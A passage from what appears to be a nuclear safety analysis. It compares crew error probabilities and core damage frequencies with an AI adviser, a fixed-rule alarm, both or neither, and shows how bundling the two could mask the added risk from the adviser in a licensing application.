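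The feedwater sequence also has no conventional system left to support the claim, because feed and bleed depends on the crew. The plant would have to add something, such as a fixed-rule alarm with its own level sensor that prompts the crew to start feed and bleed.

Suppose this alarm rescues four out of five crews that would otherwise have failed, and the adviser is wrong in 20 percent of these accidents.

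| Equipment | HEP | Core damage per million reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.02 | 2.0 |
| Adviser only | 0.064 | 6.4 |
| Alarm only | 0.004 | 0.4 |
| Both | 0.013 | 1.3 |

The alarm makes the adviser much less harmful, but only if misled crews pay attention to it. If only half of those crews recovered because of the alarm, the result with both the alarm and the adviser would be 3.1 per million, worse than with neither.

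The alarm alone is the safest choice in this accident. This fits the three regulators' advice to use the simplest suitable technology and their warning that AI may complicate a straightforward system. But if a plant installed the alarm and the adviser as one package, it could truthfully report in its application that the risk fell from 2.0 to 1.3 per million. The reviewer would have to ask for the alarm-only result to discover that adding the adviser had more than tripled the risk.
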